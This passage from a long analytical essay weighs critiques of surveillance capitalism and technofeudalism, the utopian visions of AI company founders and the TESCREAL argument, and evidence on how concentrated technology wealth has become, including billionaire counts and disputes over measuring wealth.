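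Lucas's economic objection is that most advertisers are businesses, which pay for advertising out of their own profits. What Google and Facebook can earn from advertising therefore depends on how well other companies are doing. Lucas concludes that as long as advertising is their core business, they have only a limited capacity to drive capitalism as a whole.

He adds that total certainty would be a poor commercial goal. Suppose a customer has $100 to spend, and each of three shops would make $30 from the sale. If the shops have equal chances, each will pay up to $10 for advertising, or $30 between them. If a platform could guarantee the sale to one shop, it could charge that shop $30, which is no more than it would earn from the three shops competing. Control would earn the platform more only if it made the customer spend money they would otherwise have saved, or sent them to a shop with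 a higher profit margin. A platform would value either result, but neither requires a whole society run on certainty.

Finally, Lucas objects that Zuboff treats the state as a bystander that needs better laws. Governments gathered information on their populations long before Google did, and often led the way in developing the technology. In the 1970s TRW, an American company with close ties to the CIA, held data on tens of millions of consumers, which it sold to lenders. If Lucas is right, new limits on Google's use of data would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

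### What survives of Zuboff's case

Morozov's explanation can become circular too. He explains Uber's losses as a pursuit of long-term profit, and he would presumably explain gains the same way. Unless he specifies in advance what a profit-seeking company would refuse to do, nothing a company does could count as evidence against his explanation.

Zuboff's description could also be accurate even if the platforms are motivated by profit, and people would still need to know how the platforms affect them. Lucas accepts that "surveillance capitalism" identifies something real. He worries most about uses outside shopping, such as manipulating elections, tracking protesters, and rankings that silently reinforce existing inequalities. None of these uses requires predicting or influencing people with certainty. In an evenly divided electorate, getting one voter in a hundred to switch from one side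 to the other creates a gap of two percentage points.

The Go365 case supports both sides. As Zuboff would expect, an app put pressure on people's private lives, and it did so outside advertising. But the teachers were vulnerable because they depended on their employer for health insurance. Zuboff holds that the struggle for power is no longer about class and production, yet this was a dispute between an employer and its workers, who responded by going on strike.

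Zuboff's utopian claim is the weakest part of her argument. To establish it, she would need examples of companies that gave up revenue to bring a society of certainty closer, or that kept steering people when doing so was unprofitable. None of the cases above is an example of either. Her emphasis has also shifted. In her 2019 book, Apple was the company that might have led capitalism in a better direction. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022) counts Apple among the surveillance giants and describes surveillance capitalism as "what happened when US democracy stood down". That description puts more weight on what governments allowed than on what the companies planned.

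### Are platforms still capitalist?

Another group of critics thinks the platforms have already replaced capitalism. In *Technofeudalism*, the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues that a digital trading platform looks like a market but works more like a feudal estate. The owner charges for access, and Varoufakis calls this charge "cloud rent". He thinks it has pushed profit out of the centre of the economy. In *The Age of Cloud Capital* he attributes the change to capital itself, which he says took on a new form so powerful that it destroyed capitalism.

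Ordinary monopolies already charge high prices, so Varoufakis has to explain how internet platforms differ. He told David Moscrop (2024), in *Jacobin magazine's David Moscrop reviews my Technofeudalism*, that Henry Ford and the robber barons bought governments and destroyed competitors in order to sell their own products, while today's platform owners have replaced the market and don't care about producing anything. He adds that central bank money funded these platforms. But Amazon sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, as many large shops do, so platforms may differ from older monopolies only in degree.

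The French economist Cédric Durand has a more detailed version, which Morozov reconstructs before attacking it. In the usual Marxist account, feudal peasants had their own tools and land to work, and lords took part of the harvest by force or the threat of it. The lords had little reason to make farming more productive. Capitalists, by contrast, have to invest, because otherwise a competitor with lower costs will take their customers. Durand thinks digital technology weakens this pressure, because people can't easily leave the platforms that hold their data, and companies can profit from patents, exclusive data and control of supply chains. Another economist, Duncan Foley, compares the technology giants to the owner of a waterfall, who can charge mills for using the water without doing any work.

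Morozov, who says he briefly used the language of digital feudalism himself around 2016, replies that these companies do a great deal of work. Alphabet raised its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov asks why an idle landlord wouldn't dismiss everyone and stop spending. He also thinks Google's search index doesn't fit the landlord comparison, because Google doesn't own the pages in it and any company with enough money could build another.

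His figures are strong evidence against the waterfall comparison, but they don't show that the companies receive no rent. A marketplace that can overcharge sellers because all the buyers are there is collecting rent even if it spends heavily on new warehouses. A company can earn both rent and profit, though Durand and Morozov often write as if it must be either a landlord or a capitalist.

Most people who warn of techno-feudalism describe an outcome that nobody planned, which puts them closer to the amplification thesis. Morozov mentions a few people on the radical right, though, who want it. In 2010 the programmer and writer Curtis Yarvin imagined a search engine called Feudl, which would respect what he regarded as natural hierarchies. He later put some of his ideas into Urbit, a computing project that the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. Urbit is better evidence of a utopian project than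 a speech is, because someone paid to build it. But Thiel's funding was one man's side investment, and it doesn't show that such ideas guided Amazon or Google.

Durand sees plans by Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X to issue their own currencies as a step towards libertarian fantasies. Walmart's inclusion suggests a more ordinary motive, since a retailer with its own means of payment can avoid card fees. Whatever the motive, Durand warns that central banks could lose control of the financial system if such currencies became common enough.

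Morozov thinks talk of fiefdoms also hides how much these companies owe to the American state, especially its military spending and surveillance during the Cold War and the War on Terror. Durand answers that the Trump administration is now letting private companies take over political functions, while in China the Communist Party has kept control. They were still debating this in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), where one position discussed was that the Republican Party had tamed the technology billionaires.

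### What the spending shows

The investment figures have grown much larger since Morozov's first essay. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand, 2025) cites his August 2025 observation that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and that they were competing fiercely and cutting the prices of AI services. To Morozov, a company that sells cloud computing supplies other businesses with equipment, much as Siemens sells them machines.

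Durand replies that feudal lords also spent fortunes competing with each other, on castles and wars. He looks instead at the whole economy, using figures for the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States. Net private investment (what companies spend on buildings and equipment, minus what wears out) collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered. Productivity growth has been falling since the mid-1990s. Durand thinks this is because other companies have to pay the technology giants so much that investing becomes less profitable.

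The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Productivity growth began to slow before Google was founded and long before cloud computing was a significant expense for most companies. The financial crisis is an obvious cause of the collapse in investment. Durand accepts that finance, inequality and government policy also matter, but still thinks the decline is enough to refute Morozov. To show that it is, he would need evidence that industries that depend more on the platforms cut their investment more than similar industries that depend on them less. His figures also end in 2024, before the $320 billion plan could affect them.

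Data on individual companies could settle more of the argument. Suppose a company owns $200 billion of equipment and its investors could earn 10% elsewhere, so an ordinary return would be $20 billion a year. If it makes $50 billion, the extra $30 billion may be a temporary reward for a better product, or it may be rent. Morozov's description is the better one if competitors enter and the extra profit shrinks over the following years, while Durand's is better if the extra profit persists even though others are trying to enter.

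Investment alone can't distinguish these cases. If the same company spends another $100 billion and its profit rises by $10 billion, the new money earns only an ordinary return, but the company still earns the original $30 billion. Total spending also exaggerates growth, because computer chips soon become obsolete. If all $320 billion were spent on equipment that lasted five years, the companies would have to spend $64 billion a year just to replace it.

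Falling prices are therefore better evidence for Morozov than the size of the budgets. They show real competition in AI models, but they are weaker evidence about older businesses such as search and online retail, where the largest companies have had much longer to secure their positions. The price cuts also may not last. Durand cites the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who described capitalist competition as a constant pursuit of rents that companies can win only by renewing their technology. On that view, companies compete hard because they hope to escape competition later, so they could be spending for capitalist reasons now and still end up with something like Durand's fiefdoms.

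Spending could also reveal a company's motives, but only if it continued after profit could no longer explain it. A company that wants long-term profit should stop building data centres once it no longer expects them to make money. Large losses alone do not show another aim, since Uber's investors also accepted years of losses in the hope of winning a market. But a founder who expects superintelligence may think it worth spending almost any amount to build it first, and an ordinary profit forecast would then not reliably predict when the spending will stop.

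## Utopian beliefs among the founders of AI companies

Several people who run or finance AI companies have written about the society they hope to bring about. They disagree about who should build it and how to share its gains, and two of them predict much the same inequality that the companies' critics do.

### Four promised societies

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, which would make most other things cheap. The title refers to computer chips, which for decades doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at the same rate. After twenty years, a $400,000 house would cost about $390. He admitted that this "sounds utopian".

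Altman also expected power to shift further from workers to owners, leaving most people worse off unless governments acted. He therefore accepted something like the amplification thesis as a forecast of what happens by default. His remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the shares and money to every citizen over 18. Altman valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double within a decade, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of that is roughly $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

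A tax paid in newly issued shares would gradually dilute the existing owners. At 2.5% a year, a founder's 20% stake would shrink to about 10% in 28 years. But people who needed cash would sell their shares, and richer people would probably buy many of them. The full rate would also apply only once the economy had grown by 50%, which took 13 years the last time. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a related scheme, a public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would partly seed the fund, which would pay its returns directly to citizens. Critics consider OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page.

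In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought that within five to ten years of its arrival, it could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and help revive liberal democracy. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would go from about $2,000 to about $12,400 per person in ten years, roughly China's present level but still only a sixth of the current US level.

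Amodei would entrust much of this to a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure the supply chain for AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and build military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to other countries in exchange for their support, so a poor country's share would depend partly on its foreign policy. This plan for world order goes beyond what an ordinary software company needs, although keeping chips from China also handicaps Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

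Amodei was much vaguer about sharing the gains within a country. He wrote in 2024 that once AI could do everything cheaply, the current economic system would no longer make sense, and he suspected that even a large basic income would be only a small part of the solution. His later essays are more definite. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society" and called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he suggested paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He feared that the economy would otherwise get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

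In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the technology investment firm a16z, wants energy and intelligence to become so cheap that all physical goods cost as little as pencils. He also wants the population to grow to 50 billion or more and eventually settle other planets. He expects technologists and free markets to bring this about, and everyone to benefit through falling prices and rising wages. He argues that a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

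As evidence that the gains spread, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. Even if the estimate holds for AI, the gap between owners and everyone else could grow enormously. If a technology creates $10 trillion of value, 2% is $200 billion, or $200 million each for a thousand owners. The other $9.8 trillion, spread evenly over eight billion people, is $1,225 each. That would be a large improvement for many people, but wealth would still be more concentrated than before.

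Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has promised both abundance on Earth and a second civilisation on Mars. In a 2017 article, *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, he described a self-sustaining Martian city of a million people as insurance against extinction, and wrote that his only reason for accumulating personal wealth was to contribute to this goal. He hoped to cut the price of a ticket to about $200,000, then the price of a typical American house. On Earth, he has predicted that AI will make work optional and provide a "universal high income", but he has been much less clear about who would pay it. His own companies would supply much of the technology for both projects, including the rockets and the robots.

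### How far the visions conflict

These visions differ most sharply over how fast AI should advance. Andreessen considers slowing AI down a form of murder, because it allows deaths that AI could have prevented. He names "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had already called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for government power to block their release, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

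Altman, Amodei and Andreessen also disagree about the role of the state. Altman's vision requires a government strong enough to tax every large company and landowner in the country, and Amodei's requires an alliance of governments. Andreessen accepts that markets can finance social welfare, but lists "statism" and central planning among his enemies. Fortune (2023) read his manifesto as a political and economic defence of libertarian capitalism. On that reading, the manifesto argues for conditions in which an investment firm does well, whatever he believes about humanity's future in space.

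None of them embraces the word "utopian" without reservation. Andreessen writes that "we are not Utopians" and lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies, though a few paragraphs earlier he hopes to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Amodei thinks it is dangerous to treat technological goals as religious ones or a company leader as a prophet, but he also suspects that many people would be moved to tears if his vision came true. These disclaimers are weak evidence about whether the utopian-project thesis is right, since people can plan for a different society and still dislike the label.

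The texts do share a belief that the technology is coming anyway. Altman calls the revolution "unstoppable", and Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful market forces made AI's basic development seem inevitable. Someone who believes this can build AI with a clear conscience, since refusing would only leave the work to others. But the belief is partly about competition, so it also fits a company that would build AI for money.

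### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres think that a common ancestry matters more than these quarrels. The name TESCREAL abbreviates seven movements that they treat as one overlapping family:

- Transhumanism aims to use technology to improve human bodies and minds.
- Extropianism is a version of transhumanism devoted to unlimited growth in intelligence, lifespan and wealth.
- Singularitarianism expects machines that surpass human intelligence to transform the world very quickly.
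- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism refers here to an online community that tries to reason more accurately and worries a great deal about AI.
- Effective altruism tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the people who may live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres then trace these beliefs to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who helped to popularise the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres connect people like him to the later movements, and those movements to the donors and researchers behind the AI laboratories. They argue that the beliefs drive the race to build AGI because almost any sacrifice today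 seems justified if a technology might bring either paradise or extinction. They think this leads companies to build systems without a defined purpose, which nobody can properly test for safety.

The grouping has drawn the most objections. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine related to effective altruism, says that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a monolithic movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, complains that he is said to be in league with cosmists, although he has never met one. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, on the blog of an institute sympathetic to transhumanism, call the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory because some of the movements contradict each other. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and other help for poor people, which has little to do with AGI.

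Andreessen is especially hard to classify. Two critics in the magazine *Current Affairs* called his manifesto a "perfect example" of TESCREAL thinking, yet he attacks the worry about existential risk that supposedly unites much of the bundle. Gebru compares the quarrel between enthusiasts and pessimists to a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse, so the two sides can be rivals within one faith. Her comparison reasonably describes what they share, which is the assumption that AI will decide humanity's future. But if the bundle includes both people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to stop it, we can predict very little from membership about what anyone will do.

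The lineage has better support than critics sometimes allow, since Huxley's position and many of the donors' affiliations are on record. But an idea with ugly origins can mean something different today, so Gebru and Torres need to show that the eugenic content survived. Amodei's essay gives them some support, since it predicts that embryo screening could prevent most mental illness. However, he restricts this mainly to disease, expects it to be controversial, and elsewhere writes of people controlling their own biology. State programmes that sterilised people against their will took that control away. A critic may still worry about which lives parents will learn to regard as defective, but that worry applies to embryo screening in general and doesn't depend on the lineage.

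Utopian belief helps to explain why people worked on general AI in 2015, when OpenAI started as a nonprofit and hardly anyone expected the technology to make money soon. It explains much less about the current boom, because companies with no obvious attachment to these movements are now building similar models, and sales give them an ordinary reason to do so. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, objects that the TESCREAL story leaves out many other strands of the field's history. Torres replied that whether the account is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the omissions.

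People worried about AI risk also object that fear of a disaster is not a utopian belief. Someone can think that a new pathogen might kill millions without expecting a paradise if it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, now wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which would force the companies to stop building it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, rejects "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and complains that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024.

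Amodei is a harder case for that objection. He argues that careful developers should build AI because refusing to would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. This closely resembles the move from fearing AI to building it that Gebru and Torres describe. Yudkowsky fears AI even more than Amodei does, yet he opposes building it. So fear alone doesn't lead people to found an AI company. They must also believe that somebody will build the technology regardless and that their own team will do it better.

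### Promised freedom, actual dependence

Other writers accept that the visions are real and argue that they produce inequality. In *Muskism* (2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff describe how a promise of self-reliance produces dependence. A government that distrusts its neighbours, or a household that distrusts its government, can buy its own satellite connection, batteries and vehicles. This shifts its reliance from the local network to the company that runs the satellites and updates the software.

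The war in Ukraine shows how this can happen. Ukrainian forces used SpaceX's Starlink terminals to stay connected after Russian attacks damaged other networks, which gave them real independence from the enemy. But in 2022 Musk declined a request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. A private individual had made a military decision that a government would normally make. A supplier with no vision could have made the same decision, so Musk's reasons don't matter here. In Slobodian and Tarnoff's account, the vision matters because it makes people want the product and makes dependence on it look like freedom.

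In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take resources that belong to others, such as writers' and artists' work, and rely on badly paid workers in poorer countries to label data and filter out disturbing material. They also employ or fund so many AI researchers that they influence what the public learns about the technology. They justify all this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire must win before an evil one does. Amodei's coalition of democracies, which would offer benefits in return for support, closely resembles this mission.

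Hao's comparison shows how a sincere mission and ordinary exploitation can support each other. A manager who believes that AI will cure cancer may find it easier to accept low pay for a contractor in Nairobi. The comparison is weaker on coercion, because colonial empires ruled by armed force, while an AI company's customers can cancel and its contractors can in principle find other work, though poverty may leave them little choice. Showing that the mission itself makes matters worse would require comparing these companies with others that use the same contractors but have no utopian mission. If pay and conditions were similar, the mission would be an excuse for practices that have another cause.

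### Visions as a distraction

*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics waste their effort on the founders' utopian visions. The paper describes AI as a "world-building" project in which wealthy investors and companies strengthen their own networks of money and influence. It calls debates about the technology "decoys" because they draw attention away from those networks. The five decoys it names concern what AI is, whether it is inevitable, whether it will disrupt everything, whether it is safe, and how to regulate it. The paper adds that well-meaning critics create some decoys unintentionally.

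In Vertesi and colleagues' history of the AI boom, utopian beliefs play little part. By 2022 the technology industry had plenty of cash, and its attempts to create markets in cryptocurrency and the "metaverse" had failed. ChatGPT gave investors the opportunity they were looking for. From 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and charities had to present their work as relevant to AI, or as critical of it, to get funding. Nobody had to define the term, and Vertesi and colleagues argue that this vagueness helped the industry because money went to anything called AI. Meanwhile, cloud companies bought stakes in businesses at every layer of the supply chain. The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg also thinks the industry's grand visions serve its ordinary interests.

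The decoy argument is useful where a promise postpones something people could demand today. Altman's fund may be an example, since its full tax would wait until the economy had grown by half. But Vertesi and colleagues risk making their argument impossible to refute. If praise, criticism and regulation all strengthen the project, no observation could show that a debate had weakened it. Whether a debate about safety is a distraction also depends on whether AI is dangerous. If AI could help someone build a biological weapon, people need to discuss that even if the discussion flatters the companies.

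Amodei's recent essays also discuss the concentration of wealth and power directly, which makes them an unlikely way to distract readers from it. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost by accident". This is close to the amplification thesis, and Amodei is one of the people that thesis describes. But calling the concentration accidental is convenient for someone who gained from it, and Quartz observed that his January essay was partly "a positioning statement" for his company.

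### What public statements can show

A founder's texts are good evidence of what the founder wants others to believe, and the early ones are the least likely to be marketing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research and was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. A 2016 research paper he links to confirms that he was working on risks by then. The evidence for his reasons for joining is mostly his own account, written after he had become the head of a very valuable company.

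Supporting a policy that would cost the speaker money is weaker evidence of sincerity when the policy is unlikely to be adopted. If a tax would cost a company $1 billion a year and has a 1% chance of becoming law, supporting it has an expected cost of $10 million a year, and a reputation for responsibility could easily be worth more than that. Pledges are easier to check. Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and in some years the public will be able to see whether they did. Even if they do, a donor who gives away $8 billion out of $10 billion still has $2 billion, and usually chooses how the $8 billion is spent.

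Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to decide how fast AI should advance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown while the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. The concern could still be real, because a founder might think that a richer Anthropic could do more to make AI safe. But a founder who believed this and one who only wanted the money would both have gone ahead with the sale, which illustrates why outsiders can't settle the matter by reading more essays.

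According to Karpf, Anthropic was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's current output. No company could earn that much without taking over a large part of the work that people now do. The mass job losses forecast in Amodei's essays and the revenue forecast in the sales pitch therefore rest on the same assumption about what AI will be able to do. Someone would have equally good reason to describe that future as close whether they sincerely feared it or only wanted to sell shares in it.

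## How concentrated technology wealth is

Although outsiders can't check a founder's beliefs, they can estimate a founder's wealth, because most technology fortunes consist of shares in one or two companies and stock exchanges publish the prices of listed shares. The amplification thesis requires that technology is widening the gap between the richest people and everyone else, which the size of these fortunes alone doesn't prove. The claim of entrenchment also requires that the same people or families stay at the top.

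### Three counts of the world's billionaires

*Billionaire Census 2026* (Imberg and Shaban, 2026), written for the data company Altrata, counted 3,795 billionaires with $15.1 trillion in 2025. Forbes counted 3,428 with $20.1 trillion, according to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026). *A riqueza dos bilionários do mundo está crescendo mais rápido* (Cohen, 2026), the Brazilian version of a June article in the New York Times, gives the same total, which it says is nearly a fifth of the world's annual output. The newest count, which UBS (2026) published on 3 December, has 3,302 billionaires with $19.7 trillion.

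Altrata counted the most billionaires but reported the lowest total wealth. Its average is $4.0 billion per billionaire, compared with $5.9 billion for Forbes and $6.0 billion for UBS, so missing people can't explain the lower total. Forbes used share prices from 1 March 2026 (Style Rave, 2026), while Altrata's figure is for 2025, but this explains only part of the gap between them. Forbes's total grew by $4 trillion in a whole year, which is less than the $5 trillion gap.

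The rest must come from how each organisation defines and values a fortune. Forbes sometimes treats a family as one entry, such as "Bernard Arnault & family" in the ranking reproduced by Scripps News (2026), whereas Altrata counts individuals. Unlisted companies have no market price, so every compiler has to estimate what a stake in one is worth, and outsiders can't check most of these estimates. Such stakes make up about a third of the average billionaire's portfolio in Altrata's data, so valuing them 30% higher would raise the total by about 10%. Altrata uses its own valuation model, and UBS (2025) says its figures come from a database and method it shares with the accountancy firm PwC.

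Estimates of billionaire wealth agree more closely on its growth than on its total. Forbes and UBS both report a rise of about 25% in their latest year, and UBS reports a rise of about 120% since 2017, not adjusted for inflation.

Altrata reports that the 29 people worth more than $50 billion hold 27.2% of all billionaire wealth between them, up from 7.2% in 2017, but the group had only ten members then. A fixed threshold exaggerates concentration when share prices rise. If every fortune doubled, everyone who had between $25 billion and $50 billion would join the group and its share would rise, though nobody's share of the total had changed.

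Comparing the ten richest people in each year avoids this problem. The eight largest fortunes on Forbes's March 2026 list total $2.29 trillion, and the ninth and tenth can't be larger than the eighth, which was $154 billion. The ten richest therefore held between 11% and 13% of billionaire wealth. Altrata's 2017 figure for ten people was 7.2%, so the top ten's share grew by roughly 60% to 80%, although this estimate is imprecise because the figures come from different compilers. That is a large increase in nine years, but much smaller than the apparent near-quadrupling under Altrata's threshold.

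### Technology's part of it

Technology accounts for few of the world's billionaires but most of the largest fortunes. In Altrata's census, 7.5% of billionaires work mainly in technology and 19.6% in banking and finance. About a fifth of the people in Bloomberg's daily ranking of the 500 richest made their money in technology. At the end of September 2026, that fifth held $4.6 trillion, or 36% of the 500's combined wealth, according to Skai.gr's *Η AI απογειώνει τις περιουσίες των δισεκατομμυριούχων* (2026). Nine of the ten richest people had built their fortunes through American technology companies.

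These roughly 100 technology billionaires gained $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a record for that period, while the other 400 lost a combined $62 billion. If the same people were on the list throughout, their share of the 500's total wealth rose from about 31% to 36% in those nine months.

Elon Musk gained $310 billion, about 40% of the net increase for all 500. His wealth consists mainly of shares in Tesla and SpaceX, which merged with his AI company, xAI, and listed on the stock market in June. Forbes had valued his fortune at $839 billion in March, half a trillion dollars more than a year earlier, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026). His fortune was then 4.2% of the wealth of all the billionaires on the list.

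Particle.news' *Forbes 2026 Billionaires List Sets Records as Musk’s Wealth Hits $839 Billion* (2026), a summary of the Forbes list, counts at least 86 fortunes that come largely from AI, which is only 2.5% of the list. Of these, 42 were new in the past year. The AI boom did more for people who already owned large technology companies. The fortune of Michael Dell, who founded his computer company in 1984, grew by 81% in nine months to $254 billion as the company sold more equipment to data centres.

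Altrata tried to measure AI's effect by dividing the 150 listed companies that contribute most to billionaire wealth into those that had invested at least $30 million in AI and those that hadn't. The market value of the AI investors grew by 23% more over 2024 and 2025. Shaban, who co-wrote the census, told Gioino (2026, *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*) that the figure was not precise, because some billionaires built AI companies while others only used AI to cut costs. It is also unclear whether AI investment caused the faster growth, since companies that were already growing fast had more money to invest in AI.

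UBS's report offers a little evidence on motives. UBS identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who commit a lot of money and time to ambitious ventures with very uncertain outcomes. They own $5.6 trillion, or 28% of billionaire wealth, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of that. UBS also surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients, who gave both long-term value creation and support for breakthrough innovation among their main reasons for such investments. We would expect these answers if pursuing a mission is usually also profitable, so they don't favour either thesis.

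### What the autumn falls took back

Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The world's leading billionaires lost $273 billion in October (Martignoni, 2026, *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026*). On 5 November, the 500 people on Bloomberg's billionaires index lost $185 billion, including $79.7 billion lost by Musk (凤凰网, 2026, *彭博亿万富豪身家一夜缩水1850亿美元，黄仁勋跌出全球前十*). That was the fourteenth-largest daily loss since the index began in 2012, but only about 1.4% of the group's wealth. Later that month, the world's five richest people lost $146 billion in one day (Alabi, 2026, *World’s five richest lose $146B as Nasdaq falls 5.3%*).

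Reports of daily losses exaggerate the damage because recoveries get less attention. Musk lost more than $150 billion on those two November days together, yet he ended the month $22 billion richer than he began it, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Comparing Forbes's estimates for March and December gives a better idea of how much the falls took back:

| Person and main company | 1 March 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Change |
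|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla) | $839bn | $890bn | +$51bn |
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | $224bn | $377bn | +$153bn |
| Larry Page (Google) | $257bn | $244bn | −$13bn |
| Sergey Brin (Google) | $237bn | $225bn | −$12bn |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | $222bn | $218bn | −$4bn |
| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | $190bn | $150bn | −$40bn |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | $154bn | $133bn | −$21bn |

Five of the seven were poorer in December than in March, but Bezos and Musk had gained so much that the group was still $114 billion richer. Dell lost roughly half of what he had gained by September. Ellison's decline started earlier. According to *Larry Ellison a pierdut într-un an 169 de miliarde de dolari* (Popa, 2026), he had lost $169 billion in a year by early November, and Oracle was planning to raise $20 billion from new shares and bonds to pay for data centres.

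Musk became the first person worth $1 trillion in June but fell below that level in less than two weeks (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*). He passed it again in October and fell back below it after three days (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*). Such swings affect founders' wealth more than their power. Falling share prices reduce what founders can buy with their shares or borrow against them. They don't reduce founders' control of the company, because a founder with 20% of the votes still has 20% after the price halves.

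### A few companies in the stock market

Seven technology companies (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) also made up about a third of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, up from about an eighth in 2016. The index tracks 500 large American companies and weights each by the market value of its publicly tradable shares. If the share prices of those seven companies fell by 25% and all the others stayed the same, the index would fall by about 8%.

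This concentration is different from the concentration of personal wealth. A few companies can dominate an index while millions of people own their shares, and ownership can be very unequal even in a country where all the companies are small. But because the stock market depends so heavily on a few companies, anyone who saves through an ordinary index fund has a large share of that money in technology, whether or not they intended to.

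### The rest of the distribution

Billionaires are too few to show how wealth is distributed across a whole society. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of US households owned 31.7% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1989. The poorer half owned about 2.5%. The Fed combines quarterly national totals with a detailed household survey that is done every three years. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on Forbes's list, so the Fed adds their wealth separately. Between surveys, it has to estimate how each group's share of each kind of asset has changed.

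The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, estimates in its 2026 report that the richest tenth of adults worldwide own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own more than 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995.

Technology founders account for only part of these trends. The top 1%'s share of American wealth has risen by almost nine percentage points since 1989, when it was about 23%. Bloomberg's technology billionaires own $4.6 trillion, which is less than 3% of American household wealth. Even if all of them were American and had owned nothing in 1989, their fortunes would explain at most about a third of the increase. Technology companies' full effect is larger because their other shareholders are also mostly well off, but owners of private businesses, property and financial firms have gained too.

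### Disputes over measurement

Governments tax income far more often than wealth, so economists often have to work out wealth from income. They divide the income a person reports from an asset by the asset's assumed rate of return:

wealth = income ÷ rate of return

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used this method in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016) to estimate that the top 0.1%'s share of American wealth rose from 7% in the late 1970s to 22% in 2012, almost as high as in 1929.

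Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick objected in *Top Wealth in America* that this method assumes everyone earns the same return on the same kind of asset. Suppose someone reports $1 million in interest. At a 1% return, they must own $100 million in bonds and deposits, but at 5% they own only $20 million. Smith, Zidar and Zwick found that rich people earn higher interest than others, so using a single average rate makes them look richer than they are. In a 2021 version of their paper, they estimated that the top 0.1%'s share of wealth rose from 7% to 14% between 1978 and 2016, about half the increase Saez and Zucman found.

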